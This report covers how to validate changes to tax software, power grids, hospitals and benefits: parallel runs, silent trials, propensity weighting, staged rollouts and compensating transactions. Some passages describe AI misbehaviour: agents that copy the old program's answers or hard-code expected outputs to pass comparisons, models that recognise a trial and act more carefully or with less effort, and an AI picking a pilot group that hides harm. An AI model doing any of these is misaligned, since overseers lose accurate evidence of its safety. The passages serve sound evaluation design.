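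The remedy is to have the AI choose the test inputs and use the old program's outputs as the correct answers. Lingamneni (2026), in *Agentic Method for Deterministic Validation of Legacy Code Migration*, tried this on COBOL programs translated into Java. Both versions ran on ordinary computers, with stand-ins for the mainframe systems they would normally connect to. Agents searched for inputs that would send the program down paths it had not yet taken, then varied those inputs to see whether the two versions still agreed. When the search got stuck, an analyser looked for the condition that was blocking the path.

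The study covered three programs of 430 to 4,114 lines. It measured success by branch coverage, the share of the program's either-or decisions whose outcomes the tests triggered. Coverage was nearly complete for two open-source programs and 91.9% for an internal one that resembled real business software. The Java gave the same answer as the COBOL in every test case that the method accepted.

This deals with the misunderstanding about soldiers if the search finds an input with a soldier in it. About 8% of the business program's branches remained untested, and these probably include the conditions that rarely arise. Reaching a branch also doesn't test every value that can pass through it. For example, a debt with exactly $10 of interest will go through the rounding step without revealing that the step is wrong. If a stand-in returns data that the real mainframe never would, the two versions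 may produce the same output in a situation that never occurs. Together, the IRS's two programs are almost 50 times as long as the largest program in the study.

An agent that can see the old program's answers can match them by copying them. The testers at Vals AI check every submission for this and give no marks to a translation that secretly runs the original program, copies its files or has the expected answers written into the code. An agency should do the same, and also keep the comparison program and its tolerances out of the agent's reach.

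Engineers also have to judge an honest agent's code on cases the agent hasn't seen. A parallel run has a major advantage over policy models here, because new cases arrive every week. If the agent finishes its work on Friday, the returns that arrive on Monday can't have influenced the code.

### Changes that should alter the output

A parallel run needs a correct output to compare against, and many proposed changes don't have one. Suppose a legislature halves the interest rate on tax debts below $1,000. The old program is still right for larger debts, so any difference there is a fault in the new program. For smaller debts the old program is now wrong, so matching outputs would show that the change had failed.

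The old output can still be useful. If the routine charges simple interest, the new charge on a small debt should be half the old one, within a cent for rounding, and the comparison program can check that on every account. When engineers can't find such a simple relationship, they need someone to work out the correct answers independently, using the text of the law, at least for a sample that includes debts just above and below $1,000. That person should not rely on the AI's explanation of the rule, for the same reason that the AI should not write the tests.

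It helps to convert the program first and change the rule afterwards. Any difference between the old program and the converted one is then suspect, and engineers can check the rule change by comparing the converted program before and after it. If an AI proposes doing both at once, that may save some time, but someone then has to separate the intended differences from the accidental ones case by case.

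Long projects can't fully separate converting the code from changing what it does. Tax law changes almost every year, so while programmers are converting tax software, they have to make each change in both the old code and the new. If the same person or AI misreads the new law and makes both changes, the outputs will match even though both are wrong.

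## Recording recommendations without carrying them out

A parallel run works because the old program supplies an answer to compare against in every case. Most advice to a grid operator or a doctor has no such reference. Engineers can still run the AI in shadow mode, where it makes recommendations from live data, people decide as they did before, and a log records both. Hospitals call this a silent trial. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) places this step after simulator tests and before a limited release.

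Suppose operators expect a power line to overload tomorrow afternoon. The AI recommends changing the connections inside a substation to reroute some of the power. The operators instead pay one power station to produce less and another to produce more. The log will contain the forecast, the AI's advice, the operators' choice and what the day cost, but not what it would have cost if they had taken the advice.

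### What the log can measure

Some faults are visible even when nobody knows the best decision. Engineers can see whether the AI crashed, missed a deadline or recommended something impossible, such as opening a switch that was already open.

Westerbeck, Hilfrich and Witthaut (2026) report in *Transmission Topology Optimization using accelerated MapElites* that Belgian grid planners try to settle on switching actions within 30 minutes and that German planners take about 45. An AI's suggestions therefore have to arrive within 15 minutes to leave time for review. The researchers' optimiser meets that limit, and a shadow run would show whether it still does under difficult conditions.

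Engineers can also count how often the AI agrees with the experts, provided the experts decide before they see its advice. *Real-world Deployment and Evaluation of PErioperative AI CHatbot (PEACH)* (2024) describes a Singapore trial of a chatbot that advises on preparing patients for surgery. Five nurses and five junior doctors had to finalise each decision before consulting the chatbot. They then recorded whether its advice matched what they had agreed with a senior doctor.

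*Proposal of an AI-Based Support Assistant for the ALICE-FIT Detector Setup* (2025) also suggests comparing the AI's recommendations with the commands of control room operators at CERN, the physics laboratory. But the operators would see those recommendations in their alert panel, so a high rate of agreement might only mean that they followed the AI.

### Silent trials in hospitals

Medicine has a lot of experience with this method. *STEP* (2026) cites a review that found 75 silent evaluations in 16 countries. *STEP* defines a silent trial as one in which a frozen AI system runs on live data and clinicians can't see its predictions. Freezing the system matters because an update halfway through would leave the hospital with a record of two different systems. *A scoping review of silent trials for medical artificial intelligence* found no formal guidelines for such trials. The leader of a project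 to write guidelines wants the trials to become mandatory, according to the University of Adelaide's *Calls for global guidelines for safer AI use in medicine*.

A silent run can catch failures that tests on old data miss. In *The silent trial*, Kwong, Erdman and colleagues (2022) tested a model that reads ultrasound images of infants' swollen kidneys and predicts which ones have a blockage that needs surgery. On old images, its AUROC (the chance that it ranks a randomly chosen blocked kidney above a randomly chosen unblocked one) was 0.90. In the silent trial it was 0.50, no better than chance. The model flagged all 523 kidneys as blocked, although only 136 were.

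The team first suspected a change in the patients, who were younger than before and more often had the blockage on the right side. Giving the model that information barely helped. The main cause was that the old images were JPEG files and the new ones were PNG files. When the team saved the new images as JPEGs, the score rose to about 0.85. The team then retrained the model on both sets of images, and it scored 0.91 on 711 kidneys in a second silent trial. The fault did not affect anyone's treatment because the doctors never saw the predictions.

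Twelve models in *DEPLOYR* (2023), which predict laboratory results at Stanford, had a smaller drop in performance. They generally scored several percentage points lower when run silently than on archived data. One likely reason is that the archive included information that the live system did not yet have when it made its prediction.

These figures compare old data with a silent trial. Much less is known about the gap between a silent trial and live use, when staff see the predictions and act on them. *Systematic review and longitudinal analysis of implementing Artificial Intelligence* covers systems that warn when a hospital patient is getting worse. Only two of the groups it reviewed had used the same measures before and after introducing their system.

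Staff can also trust a machine too readily, a problem known as automation bias. *Systematic prioritisation of AI-detected chest X-ray abnormalities for optimised lung cancer detection* describes a British evaluation that avoided this risk by hiding the AI's results from radiologists. The evaluation therefore could not show how radiologists would respond to those results.

### Why agreement is a poor substitute for outcomes

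A prediction is easier to score than a piece of advice. *Clinically-applicable prediction of hospital stay and patient similarity retrieval in paediatric cardiology* reports six months of silent predictions of length of stay for 1,052 hospital admissions. The hospital could check each prediction because it could see how long the patient actually stayed, whatever the AI had predicted. But a grid operator can carry out only one option at a time and never learns how the others would have turned out.

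Many evaluations fill this gap by measuring agreement with experts, which penalises advice that is better than the experts' own. Suppose operators pick the best option in 800 of 1,000 decisions. An AI that always picks the best option agrees with them 80% of the time, while one that copies all their mistakes agrees 100% of the time. The kidney trial had a milder version of this problem. Kwong and colleagues counted a kidney as blocked if surgeons operated on it, so if the model had spotted a blockage that the surgeons missed, they would have counted it as an error.

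An agreement score also counts near-ties as mistakes. On one grid that Westerbeck and colleagues studied, the best plan cut the predicted overloads from 2,637 MW to 905 MW, and a plan with two fewer changes cut them to 918 MW. The 13 MW difference is barely larger than an ordinary forecast error, and operators would probably prefer the simpler plan. On the other grid, some switching actions helped only in combination and made things worse individually, so an operator who carried out half of such a plan would learn nothing about its value.

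Experts can learn more from the log if they review the disagreements without knowing which option came from the AI. Engineers can also run both options on a digital twin of the network, although the twin's errors affect the comparison.

Even a simulated comparison can be unfair. *Integrated Topology and Redispatch Optimization of Real-World Power Transmission Systems using Branch-and-Benders-Cut* (2026) tested an optimiser on past situations in the German grid, where its switching plans cut simulated redispatch by about 7% compared with no switching. The researchers did not compare its plans with what operators had actually done. Operators may have had newer forecasts during the day, and the model left out some of their constraints. The operators also pointed out that some proposed actions might not be worth the effort of coordinating with power station staff, which a simple score for agreement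 or overloads would not measure.

### Weighting the decisions that match

The standard statistical repair is inverse propensity weighting. It uses only the decisions in which operators happened to choose the AI's option, because only those reveal how that option turned out. The less likely a match was, the more it counts:

estimated average outcome = (1 ÷ n) × sum over matching decisions of (outcome ÷ p)

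Here n is the number of logged decisions, including those that don't match. The propensity, p, is the probability that operators would choose the AI's option in that situation. Analysts usually estimate it from similar past decisions. *AI as an intervention* recommends this general kind of method, called off-policy evaluation, alongside silent trials.

The weights are necessary because the matches are not a random sample. Suppose operators choose the AI's option more often when the grid is quiet:

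| Grid | Logged decisions | p | Matches | Weight (1 ÷ p) | Average cost of matches |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quiet | 500 | 10% | 50 | 10 | €10,000 |
| Busy | 500 | 2% | 10 | 50 | €70,000 |

A plain average of the 60 matches gives €20,000, which is too low because most matches come from quiet periods, while the log is split evenly between quiet and busy periods. Weighting the matches to reflect that split gives (50 × 10 × €10,000 + 10 × 50 × €70,000) ÷ 1,000 = €40,000.

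The method becomes unreliable when matches are rare. If operators choose the AI's option 2% of the time, 1,000 logged decisions yield about 20 usable cases, each with a weight of 50. If those cases cost €30,000 on average, with a standard deviation of €20,000, the estimate is €30,000, give or take about €16,000. Much of the uncertainty comes from the number of matches, since 25 matches instead of 20 would raise the estimate to €37,500. Analysts can avoid this effect by dividing by the sum of the weights instead of the number of logged decisions, but the margin is still about €9,000.

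If operators never choose the AI's option, p is zero and the estimate is undefined. A tiny p can be more misleading because the formula still returns a number. If p is 0.1%, there is a 37% chance that operators never choose the AI's option in 1,000 decisions, and the formula then gives an average cost of €0 for the AI's advice.

This limitation is serious because an AI adviser is most useful when it finds options that people have not considered. Westerbeck and colleagues counted about ten billion billion combinations of up to three substation changes and two disconnections on the larger of their two grids. Planners currently choose from experience, so they will rarely pick the same combination as the optimiser.

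The formula also assumes that the log records every reason for the operators' choices that affects the outcome. If operators follow the AI's switching plan only when a repair crew is already at the substation to deal with a stuck switch, the plan will look safer than it would be without a crew. A longer log won't correct this unless it records where the crews were.

Asking operators to write down their reasons helps, but randomisation is more reliable. When operators consider two options equally safe, they can toss a coin, which makes p exactly 50% and independent of any hidden reason. *DEPLOYR* includes a way to randomise how the system delivers predictions, so that hospitals can measure their effect on care. But once a coin toss can put the AI's advice into practice, the trial is no longer a shadow run.

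### Plans with several steps

The log is even less informative about a plan that unfolds over time. *GridOptions Tool*, by Viebahn, Kop and colleagues, describes software at the Dutch grid operator TenneT that recommends how to connect the network at each point in the coming day. Suppose its plan has one change at 8:00 and another at 14:00. If the operators do something else at 8:00, the grid will be in a different state at 14:00, and the second change may no longer make sense.

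The AI can make a new recommendation at 14:00, but it starts from the situation the operators created. From the first disagreement onwards, reviewers can use the log to judge individual recommendations but not the AI's plan. A bad planner could look good in such a log because the operators would keep returning the grid to a safe state before its next recommendation.

Analysts can apply the weighting to whole plans by multiplying the probabilities of a match at each step. If a plan has five steps and each has a 50% chance of a match, all five match on about 31 days in 1,000. If the chance at each step is 10%, all five match on one day in 100,000, or about once in 270 years.

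### AI advice in grid control rooms

*Power Grid Topology Control* (2026) describes GridOptions as the first decision-support tool for this kind of switching in real control rooms. The first version covered nine substations. In simulations, simple plans often cut the load on congested lines by 10–20%, and the tool's plans were significantly better than those operators often considered. Viebahn and colleagues left checking the plans afterwards against snapshots of the real grid for future work.

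TenneT gave its operators a fixed shortlist of plans, to be updated about once a month, because operators need time to understand an unfamiliar plan before using it. A shortlist should also make evaluation easier, since operators will choose each plan more often and produce more matches.

Viebahn, Ayedh and colleagues (2025), in *User Experience Evaluation of an AI-Based Decision-Support Tool*, tested the tool with all eight senior operators who use it, and the operators liked it. All eight completed the set tasks, some with help, and their trust in AI averaged 69 out of 100. The test included no cases of poor advice, so it could not show whether operators would notice a bad plan.

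California's grid operator uses AI to review requests to take equipment out of service. Khuhro writes in *Generative and Agentic AI in Grid Operations* that the system checks more than 500 requests for the next day in under eight minutes, and that human reviewers make the final decision. Khuhro works for OATI, which built the system, and doesn't report how often it misses a problem. According to Latitude Media's *Under the hood of CAISO's AI outage management pilot*, staff tested four agents separately during the 2025 pilot, and the first measure of success was time saved. Time saved is easy to measure, but it can also come from reviewers checking less carefully.

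Other organisations are at an earlier stage or have narrower aims:

- Planners at two European grid operators are testing the optimiser that Westerbeck and colleagues built. Its published results are simulations of a single moment on each grid.
- NESO, the British system operator, found that switching optimisers were still confined to test environments or limited control-room support.
- EPRI (2026), an American research institute, has added basic suggested actions to an assistant that helps operators interpret alarms.
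- Khan (2026), in *First GridAdvance Summit Explores Applying AI to the RTO*, rules out autonomous operation at the American grid operator PJM and says that operators' discretion matters more than ever.

A hospital-style silent trial would also compare the AI's advice, which operators would not see, with the operators' own choices and what happened next. The trial would need a complete record of what the AI read and recommended, which Wilden's expert doubts most utilities could produce.

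### When the AI recognises a trial

A shadow run is useful only if the AI would give the same advice when that advice will be carried out. This is a reasonable assumption for a conventional optimiser, which works the same way whether or not anyone uses its results. It is less safe for language models, because developers and outside testers have found that some models can recognise a test and behave better when they do. In some experiments, models misbehaved more often when researchers suppressed the internal activity linked to this recognition.

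A shadow run is harder for an agent to recognise than an artificial test because the inputs are real. But the agent may notice that its advice never takes effect. If it recommends closing a switch at 8:00 and finds it still open at 9:00, day after day, it can infer that nobody is acting on its recommendations. A prompt that mentions a trial would reveal this more directly.

If the model is more careful during the shadow run than in live use, the log will overstate its safety. Neither a longer log nor inverse propensity weighting can correct this, because all the recorded advice was given under test. The log could also understate the model's safety if the model puts in less effort when its advice has no effect.

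Engineers can remove some of the clues that distinguish a shadow run from live operation by using the same prompts and tools in both. They can also start each decision without any memory of earlier advice, although this makes it harder to test a model that has to plan ahead. After the model goes live, they should compare its recommendations with those from similar situations in the shadow run. A sudden change would be a warning, but a model that behaves differently only in rare emergencies could go unnoticed for months.

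## Releasing a change in stages

A shadow run can't show how people or equipment respond to a change, because nothing changes for them. The change eventually has to be tried on the live system. A staged rollout starts that trial small, so a mistake affects only a few users, towns or machines at first.

### The procedure

The team begins by choosing the first group to receive the change, ideally at random. A random group resembles everyone else, so any later difference between them probably comes from the change. Volunteers and easy cases are less informative. If a tax agency starts its new interest routine on accounts with one late payment, a smooth first month reveals little about accounts with ten. Someone other than the AI that proposed the change should draw the group, because an AI that wants its proposal to pass could pick people who are unlikely to show the harm.

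Governments often have to select whole areas instead of individuals for the first stage. People in one area share employers and a benefits office, so if the only pilot town loses a factory, the effects of the closure will look like effects of the new rule. Thirty small towns are therefore a better first group than one city with the same total population.

Before the release, the team writes down what it will measure, what result will halt the rollout, and who can order the halt. These stopping rules are much harder to agree on once a schedule is slipping, as the IRS showed when it dropped its requirement for 38 clean cycles. The team should also decide in advance how often it will check the data. If a single check has a 5% chance of a false alarm, ten checks of the same growing data set have about a 19% chance of producing at least one, unless the team demands stronger evidence at each check.

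The team then waits and compares the first group with people whose rules have not yet changed, rather than with the group's own past, because complaints about tax bills rise every spring. If the results are good, the team widens the release, perhaps to 10% and then to everyone. If they are bad, it withdraws the change, which prevents further harm but may not undo the harm already done.

A team can also stage a change by size, as in Xia's live trial on the solar line. A government could lower an earnings limit by €200 before lowering it by €2,000. But the effects of the small step may not predict those of the large one if many people earn just under the final limit.

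### How much harm a small release can reveal

Suppose a country of 60 million people applies a change to a random 1% of them, or 600,000. If the change harms a fraction p of the people it reaches, the chance of seeing at least one case among n people is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

| Harm strikes | Expected cases in the first 1% | Chance of at least one | Expected cases after full release |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 60 | almost 100% | 6,000 |
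| 1 in 100,000 | 6 | 99.8% | 600 |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.6 | 45% | 60 |
| 1 in 10,000,000 | 0.06 | 6% | 6 |

The first stage will therefore probably miss a harm that affects one person in a million. By the rule of three, a 95% chance of seeing at least one case requires a first group of 3 million people. If the harm is death, 60 cases matter a great deal, and the team will need a way to look for them other than waiting.

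The table also assumes that someone would recognise a case of harm as caused by the change. This is reasonable for a computer that crashes or a bill for a million euros, but most harms from a policy also happen without it. Suppose the change pushes 1 person in 10,000 into rent arrears, and 1 in 1,000 would have fallen into arrears anyway. The first group should have about 660 cases instead of 600. A count of 600 typically varies by about 24 (its square root) through chance alone, so 60 extra cases would be suspicious.

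If 1 person in 100 would have fallen into arrears anyway, the expected count is 6,000 and the usual variation is about 77, so the same 60 extra cases would be indistinguishable from chance. To detect an effect of this size at three standard deviations, the government would need a first group of roughly 11 million people, nearly a fifth of the country.

### An update that went to every customer at once

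Severe and immediate harms are the easiest to catch, but the security company CrowdStrike missed one because it did not stage a release. Its Falcon software watches customers' computers for signs of attack. CrowdStrike's *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024) reports that at 04:09 UTC on 19 July 2024, the company released a routine update to the data Falcon uses. Windows computers that received it crashed and kept restarting. TechTarget's *CrowdStrike* reports that the failure hit about 8.5 million devices. That was under 1% of all Windows devices, but it disrupted hospitals and airlines.

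CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) traces the crash to a detection rule in the update that looked at a 21st input value, when the software supplied only 20. When the program tried to read the missing value, it read past the end of its data. Part of Falcon runs in the core of the operating system, so this error crashed the whole computer.

CrowdStrike had tested the feature, but all 12 automated test cases had a wildcard in the 21st position. A wildcard accepts any value, so the program never had to read a 21st value. The first several live updates of this type also used the wildcard and went smoothly, but that was no evidence about how the first update to use the 21st value would behave. CrowdStrike also checked each update with a separate program, but that program was written to expect 21 inputs, so it shared the rule's mistake in another common-cause failure.

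A staged release would have avoided that shared mistake, because real computers would have shown the fault regardless of the assumptions built into the validator. Computers with the update crashed when they next received a certain kind of message from Windows, so releasing it to even a thousand machines should have revealed the fault quickly. If CrowdStrike had started with 1% of the affected devices, about 85,000 would have crashed instead of 8.5 million.

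CrowdStrike has since added a small first test, called a canary test, followed by releases to a series of wider groups with a waiting period after each. Customers can also choose when and where to install the updates. These updates exist to keep up with new attacks, so the company had a reason to release them quickly. But the July update was meant to collect data on possible new techniques, and an hour's delay for most customers would have done little harm by comparison.

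### Universal Credit

Britain introduced Universal Credit in stages. It replaces six older benefits with one monthly payment, and it brought stricter conditions, an online service and lower payments for some claimants. The government started with unemployed people in the north-west of England in April 2013 and had reached every area by the end of 2018.

Because the areas changed at different times, researchers could separate the reform's effect from national trends. Wickham, Bentley and colleagues (2020), in *Effects on mental health of a UK welfare reform, Universal Credit*, a study published in The Lancet Public Health, used a household survey with 52,187 working-age participants. The survey includes 12 questions about psychological distress. The researchers matched each interview to the date when Universal Credit arrived in that area, then calculated what statisticians call a difference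 in differences:

effect = (change in distress among unemployed people) − (change in distress among everyone else)

Unemployed people were already more distressed than others. This does not bias the result if the gap would have stayed constant without the reform, and the gap had been steady until Universal Credit arrived. The share of unemployed people with significant distress then rose by 6.57 percentage points relative to the comparison group (95% confidence interval 1.69 to 11.42), from a base of about 32%. Wickham and colleagues estimate that the reform caused such distress in 63,674 more people by the end of 2018, with a plausible range of about 10,000 to 117,000. They found no sign that the reform moved people into work, which was one of its aims.

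The effect on claimants may be larger, since about 27% of unemployed people were still on the old benefits. If the reform did not affect them, the rise among those who had moved to the new system was about 9 points. But the government also capped total benefits, froze benefit rates and cut housing support for tenants with spare bedrooms during this period, and the researchers accept that these changes may have contributed to the rise.

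*Impacts of the Universal Credit welfare reform on well-being*, a later study that used a different survey, found effects in the same direction. It compared low-income households in areas with and without Universal Credit, using 245,658 responses. It estimated that the reform lowered life satisfaction by 0.66 points per claimant and raised anxiety by 0.79, on scales from 0 to 10.

The finding on distress was published in February 2020, too late to guide the rollout, which had begun almost seven years earlier and reached the last area more than a year earlier. Officials could still have used it to decide how to treat later groups, since only 1.8% of employed people were receiving Universal Credit at the end of 2018. But Wickham and colleagues could not tell which part of the reform caused the harm, so officials could not learn from the finding what to repair.

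Analyzing the same survey more often would not have solved this. With half as many observations, the confidence interval would have run from about −0.3 to 13.4 points, so the researchers could not have ruled out an effect of zero. The bigger problem was that the government planned to evaluate only employment, not health. Doctors were already reporting more patients with mental health problems, but no stopping rule required the government to find out whether the change was responsible before extending it to the next area.

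A purpose-built survey could have been much faster. Suppose officials had randomized the order of the areas and asked the same 12 questions of 2,000 claimants in the first areas and 2,000 in the last. The standard error of the difference would have been about 1.5 points. Differences between areas would have increased it, but a rise of 6.57 points should still have been detectable within a year, if the distress set in that quickly.

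### When the first million installations look harmless

Some harms don't grow in proportion to the size of the release. Europe's grid runs at 50 Hz, and its frequency rises when power stations supply more than customers use. Döring, of the consultancy Ecofys, explains that German rules from 2005 and 2006 required small generators, including solar installations, to switch off immediately if the frequency reached 50.2 Hz. Solar power was negligible then, so the rule did no harm.

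Then solar power grew rapidly. One rooftop installation might supply 5 kW on a sunny day. If 1,000 of them switch off together, the grid loses 5 MW, which has little effect, but if a million do, it loses 5,000 MW within moments and a small surplus of power becomes a large shortage. The reserve shared across the European grid could cover up to 3,000 MW, according to *Grid-related ancillary services*, from the German economics ministry (BMWi). The ministry estimated the possible loss at the output of 9 to 13 large power plants and could not rule out a blackout.

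Germany's solar power grew year by year, in effect a staged rollout, but the early stages gave no warning. The grid frequency rarely reaches 50.2 Hz, and in the early years little power would have been lost if it had. Each inverter also behaved correctly when tested alone, because the rules required it to switch off at that frequency. DNV's *The German 50.2 Hz problem* therefore recommends testing the whole system as well as its components. VDE FNN, which writes Germany's technical rules for the grid, warns that a fault spread across many small plants can stay hidden for a long time and then appear suddenly when the grid splits or the frequency leaves its normal range.

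Fixing the problem was slow. FNN's *Study on the 50.2Hz problem* (2011) estimated that modifying the solar installations would cost €65 million to €175 million. An ordinance of July 2012 allowed three years for the work and exempted installations of 10 kW or less. pv magazine's *Germany retrofits 200000 PV installations to meet 50 Hz requirement* (2014) reported that the work was delayed because grid companies, owners, installers and manufacturers all had to take part. According to Clean Energy Wire, inverters now reduce their output gradually as the frequency rises, so they no longer all disconnect at the same frequency.

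Before extending the change to more units, engineers should therefore calculate what would happen if every unit with the new setting reacted at once. The calculation is simple for the solar installations, where 600,000 units at 5 kW each would use up the entire 3,000 MW reserve. It is especially important if one AI model recommends settings for thousands of devices, since it may give them all the same threshold.

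### Effects on neighbours, and effects that take years

Comparing the first group with everyone else also assumes that the change doesn't affect everyone else. Suppose a job-coaching scheme gets 100 extra claimants into work in the pilot towns, but 60 of them take jobs that people in nearby towns would otherwise have got. If officials use the nearby towns for comparison, they will see a gain of 160 jobs, when the real gain is 40. Comparing the pilot towns with more distant ones would reduce the error, but under a national scheme the losses would fall in towns that are also part of the scheme.

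Slow harms are hard to detect early, even when the groups are well separated. For example, a change might eventually cause 60 people in the first group to lose their homes, after an average of five years of growing debt. If the risk is the same every month, only about six of them will have lost their homes after half a year. The government can look for earlier signs, such as missed rent payments, but it has to know in advance which signs precede the harm. Some harms may have no early signs. If a building regulation is weakened, for instance, the effect may not be visible until there is a fire.

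### Different rules for similar people

The law can also block a staged change. Many constitutions require the state to treat similar people alike unless it has a good reason not to. A claimant who loses €500 a year because of a random draw could challenge the loss in court if a neighbour in the same circumstances keeps the money. France amended its constitution in 2003 to let laws and regulations include experimental provisions that are limited in purpose and duration.

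A pilot is easier to defend if nobody knows which rule is better and everyone will eventually come under the same one. It is also easier to defend if the government can't reach everyone at once, because some people then have to wait anyway, and a random order at least favours nobody. These arguments are weaker when the change takes away money or protection, and it would be very hard to justify making an act a crime for a random half of the population.

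Governments often avoid the difficulty by applying a new rule only to new cases. When Universal Credit was introduced in an area, existing claimants initially moved to it only if they made a new claim or their circumstances changed. But new claimants differ from existing ones. Someone who lost a job last week may be more or less distressed than someone who has been out of work for a year, and anyone who simply compared the two groups would attribute that difference to the new benefit.

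### When a release warns attackers

Staging takes time, and sometimes an opponent can learn from the first stage what is coming. The emergency repairs to PHP, the programming language behind most websites, show both problems. In October 2026, its developers fixed two flaws that could let an outsider run their own code on a server. PHP Foundation's *Today's PHP Security Release, and How We're Strengthening PHP Security* (2026) dates the first signs of one flaw to 2024. Every proposed repair risked breaking other software or creating new weaknesses, and the security team was afraid of choosing the wrong one. Work stalled and restarted for months, until outside researchers in an AI-assisted security programme showed in August 2026 how dangerous the flaw was.

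A team can't safely release a security repair to 1% of users first, because attackers can compare the repaired version with the old one, find the flaw, and use it against the other 99%. The PHP team instead shared its repair in secret with other organisations so that they could all release it together. Barnes (2026), in *Chainguard Broke the php2shell Embargo*, puts the number of organisations at close to 100.

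*PHP says AI review of critical bugs first sparked alarm in August* (Greig, 2026) reports that Calif, one of the firms that had found the flaws, leaked the secret shortly before the release when it published a video of its attack by mistake. The PHP team brought the release forward by a day, to 14:00 UTC on 21 October, but could not release at once because the repair was still being packaged. Chainguard, which distributes secure versions of software, published its repaired copies at 07:41 that morning. For more than six hours, attackers could study the repair while most users had no access to an official release.

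The PHP team's public notice, quoted by Redmond (2026) in *Critical PHP Security Release Coming Tomorrow (October 21)*, reserved the right to release early if details became public or evidence of "active exploitation" appeared. People then disagreed about what counted as evidence. Chainguard's chief executive, Dan Lorenc, believed that other security companies had confirmed attacks. Nils Adermann, a board member of the PHP Foundation, replied that those companies had seen only people probing for the flaw and failing. InfoQ's *PHP Patches Two Critical RCE Flaws That Were Already Under Attack* (2026) adds that Amazon had recorded an attempt four days before the release. There would have been much less to argue about if the notice had specified whether the trigger was a successful attack or any attempt.

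Barnes thinks Chainguard was wrong, because someone is always probing, so an embargo that ends whenever someone probes has no effect. Lorenc's best argument is that secrecy already offered little protection. Chainguard had found the same flaw by itself in one night, on 16 October, using its own tools and an AI model with a basic prompt. Attackers could have done the same, although Chainguard knew where to look because it had just learned from a researcher that something was coming in PHP.

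The damage was smaller than many feared. SC Media UK's *PHP2Shell exploitation confirmed, but mass attacks remain elusive* reported real attacks but no mass wave, and by December Irei (2026), in *PHP2Shell postmortem*, was asking whether the security industry had overreacted. But the repair was incomplete, and PHP corrected it in November along with other critical flaws, according to Arghire (2026), in *PHP Patches Seven Critical RCE Vulnerabilities*. A staged release probably would not have caught this, because it reveals crashes and slowdowns, and a remaining security hole has no visible effect until someone attacks it.

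### Twenty changes make 190 pairs

All of this assumes that the team releases one change at a time. An AI can propose twenty in an afternoon, and two changes that are harmless separately may do harm together. The number of pairs among k changes is

k × (k − 1) ÷ 2

Twenty changes make 190 pairs that could interact, and 100 make 4,950. Suppose one proposal reduces housing benefit by 60 cents for each extra euro that a claimant earns, and another reduces childcare support by 45 cents. Claimants still gain from working more under either rule alone. But if both rules apply, a family that receives both benefits loses €1.05 for every extra euro it earns.

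If a government applies all twenty changes to the same first group and rent arrears rise, it won't know which change to withdraw. Withdrawing all of them would also discard the good ones. The government could instead release them one after another, but at four weeks each, twenty changes would take a year and a half, and 1,000 would take 77 years.

Engineers often find a faulty change by splitting the batch. With twenty changes, they apply ten to one group and ten to another, see which group has the problem, and split that group's changes again. Five rounds are enough to find one bad change among the twenty. The method can mislead them if two changes cause the problem only in combination, because the split may separate the two. Both groups then look healthy, and the engineers may conclude that the original alarm was false.

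Giving each change to its own random 1% of the population makes it easy to trace faults caused by a single change, but hard to detect harm caused by two changes together. Of 60 million people, only about 6,000 would receive any particular pair. If that pair harms 1 person in 10,000, releasing both changes to everyone would harm 6,000 people, but the expected number of cases in the staged release is 0.6, which gives only a 45% chance of seeing even one.

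A better design for the same 600,000 people gives each change to a random half of them, with a separate draw for every change. Any pair of changes then reaches about 150,000 people, who should show 15 cases of the same harm. For each pair, analysts can compare people who received both changes with those who received one or neither. They need strong evidence, because 190 tests at the usual 5% level would produce nine or ten false alarms. Harms that need three changes are even harder to detect, because there are 1,140 such combinations and each would reach only 75,000 people.

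Software companies can run such a design because a program can keep track of who has which features. It would not work in a benefits office, because twenty changes can combine in more than a million ways, so nearly every claimant would have different rules and no adviser could explain them. It also does not work for a power grid, where a change in one place alters the flows everywhere else.

For laws and grids, it makes more sense to look for interactions before release. A microsimulation can run all 190 pairs on the same household records and would immediately find the family that loses €1.05. Officials could then redesign those two rules or introduce them a year apart. The simulation would miss interactions that depend on how people respond, so the government should also limit how many recent changes are under observation at any time. If the limit is five, officials have only ten pairs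 to check when something goes wrong.

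## Judging whether a change can be undone

Withdrawing a faulty change may not undo all of its effects. Suppose a government stops a claimant's €500 benefit by mistake. A clerk can restore the record by marking the claimant as eligible again, and the government can offset the loss by paying the missing €500. But if the claimant fell behind on the rent and lost their home in the meantime, neither step brings it back. A reviewer who is told that a change is reversible should therefore ask exactly what can be restored.

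| Change | Restoring the record | Offsetting the effect | What may remain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opening a switch on the grid | Close the switch | Compensate customers for an outage | Injuries and spoiled medicines |
| Lowering an earnings limit | Reinstate the old limit | Pay the missing benefit | A job that a claimant gave up to stay eligible |
| Replacing a tax program | Return to the old program | Refund wrong bills with interest | A loan that a taxpayer took out to pay one |

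### Snapshots, rollbacks and compensating actions

A snapshot is a copy of a system's data at one moment. Restoring it erases every change made since, including correct work. If engineers take a snapshot at 9:00, an agent damages the data at 10:00 and someone notices at noon, restoring the snapshot loses three hours of everyone's entries.

A transaction rollback is more precise. A database can group several updates into a transaction and keep them provisional until they all succeed. Moving €500 between two accounts takes two updates, and if the second fails, the database cancels the first. Once the database commits the transaction, making it final, a rollback can no longer undo it. The database usually stops other users from changing the records involved until the transaction ends, so a change that takes days can't stay provisional.

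*Sagas* (Garcia-Molina and Salem, 1987) proposes splitting a long transaction into a sequence of short ones, each of which commits immediately. The designer also writes a compensating transaction to amend the effects of each step. The database guarantees that it will either finish the whole sequence or run the compensating transactions for the steps already taken.

Suppose an agency moves a claimant to a new benefit by closing the old claim, opening a new one and paying the first instalment. If the payment fails, the system cancels the new claim and then reopens the old one. It works backwards because later steps may depend on earlier ones. For a short time, though, other programs can read a record that shows the claimant has no benefit. If the local council's program responds by withdrawing a tax discount, undoing the agency's steps won't restore the discount, because withdrawing it wasn't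 one of those steps.

Microsoft's *Compensating Transaction Pattern* warns that the compensating steps used to undo a change may not return the data to its original state, and can themselves fail. Microsoft therefore advises writing these steps so that they are safe to repeat. For example, "make sure payment 8041 has been refunded" is safe to repeat, but repeating "pay the claimant €500" could pay the claimant twice.

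*Robust Agent Compensation (RAC)* (2026) applies sagas to AI agents, which often change several outside systems in one task. Zhai, Li and Wang (2026) point out in *Revisable by Design* that better planning can't remove the work of undoing an action once an agent has taken it. Designers can reduce that work by adding ways to compensate and leaving irreversible steps until last. In the benefit example, the agency could check the claimant's bank details before it closes the old claim.

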